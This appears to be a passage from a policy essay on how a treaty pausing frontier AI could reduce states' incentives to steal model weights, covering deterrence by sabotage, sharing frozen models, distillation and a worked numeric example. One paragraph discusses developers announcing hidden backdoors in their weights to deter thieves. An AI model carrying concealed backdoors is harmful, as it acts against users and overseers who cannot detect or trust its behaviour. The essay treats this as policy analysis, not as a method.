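Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a more forceful deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sought a monopoly on advanced AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and in the extreme by bombing them. They think the great powers already deter each other this way, and that states should make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and opening their sites to inspection. They argue that a moratorium without verification would be ineffective, because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on.

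Their scheme deters secret training much better than it deters theft. A training project is large, takes months and sits in buildings that a rival can attack. A theft is complete as soon as the file arrives, and the thief may need only a few chips to run the model. Sabotage could stop the thief from using the model on a large scale, but it couldn't retrieve the copy. A mistaken accusation of theft could also start a conflict between nuclear powers.

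They also treat theft as a tool of deterrence. Their example of an escalation ladder puts stealing model weights on the same step as covertly sabotaging training runs, above ordinary spying and below open cyberattacks. This has some logic, since a state that can copy its rival's best model has less reason to fear that the rival will achieve a monopoly, and less reason to resort to bombing. A treaty that made theft impossible would remove that reassurance and would need good inspections to replace it. Negotiators would also have to choose between keeping theft as a legitimate response and punishing it as a violation, because a state can't expect both.

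Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a cheap way to make stolen weights less valuable. Developers could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights that might expose anyone using a stolen copy to attack. Even if the announcement were a bluff, an intelligence service would have to search the model before trusting it with sensitive work, and it could never be sure that no backdoors remained.

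### Sharing the frozen models

Rivals have less reason to steal a model they can already use. If the leader gave other treaty members access to its frozen models, a stolen copy would be a smaller improvement on what the thief could use legally.

To bring the payoff of a theft at the start of a 12-month freeze down to the 24.5 lead-months it would be worth in a race, rivals would need access to a model less than two months behind the one they could steal. In a 36-month freeze, the gap would have to be under three weeks. Sharing last year's model would make little difference, so the leader would have to share a model very close to its best.

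The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. A pause treaty could promise lagging states the economic benefits of existing frontier models in return for not training their own models to that level. This would also answer part of China's complaint that American proposals for a slowdown are designed to preserve an American lead. The arrangement would suit companies and ordinary government departments.

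Remote access to the leader's model would suit intelligence services badly, because they would not send their questions to servers in a rival country, where the owner could read them, refuse them or cut off the service during a crisis. A model that refuses to help with hacking also would not replace a stolen copy with the refusals removed. The leader could put a copy in a jointly guarded data centre on the rival's territory, but the model would then be much easier to steal. *The Closing Window* warns that even when a small group shares a model, verifying that nobody has copied it further is extremely difficult.

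Sharing would also let rivals distil the frozen models, unless the treaty banned distillation. Distillation would further reduce the reward for theft, but it would end the leader's advantage, and American companies and officials have spent much of 2026 trying to stop this kind of copying. To accept this, the United States would have to value the pause more than its lead.

### Using several remedies together

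Because the rule multiplies p, v and G, moderate improvements in each can combine into a large one. For example, a full freeze lasting 36 months would raise the gain from theft to 11.3 times its race value. With the stepped schedule described above, the multiple falls to 5.1. If the leader also gives rivals access to models that stay 3.5 months behind its best, the stolen copy is ahead for only the first year and the multiple falls to 1.7. If better security then cuts the chance of success from 20 to 10 percent, the expected gain is about 0.9 times what it was in the race. None of these steps requires SL5 or a reliable way to trace hackers.

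The example assumes that the remedies don't undermine each other. Sharing gives outsiders more contact with the models, so the chance of theft might not fall by half. The steps also allow seven months' worth of progress in two years, which is more than MIRI would accept. A thief outside the treaty would get neither the shared access nor the right to buy enough chips to use the higher limits. That thief's gain would remain close to what it would be under a full freeze, and only security, monitoring of chips outside the treaty and the threat of retaliation would reduce the incentive to steal.
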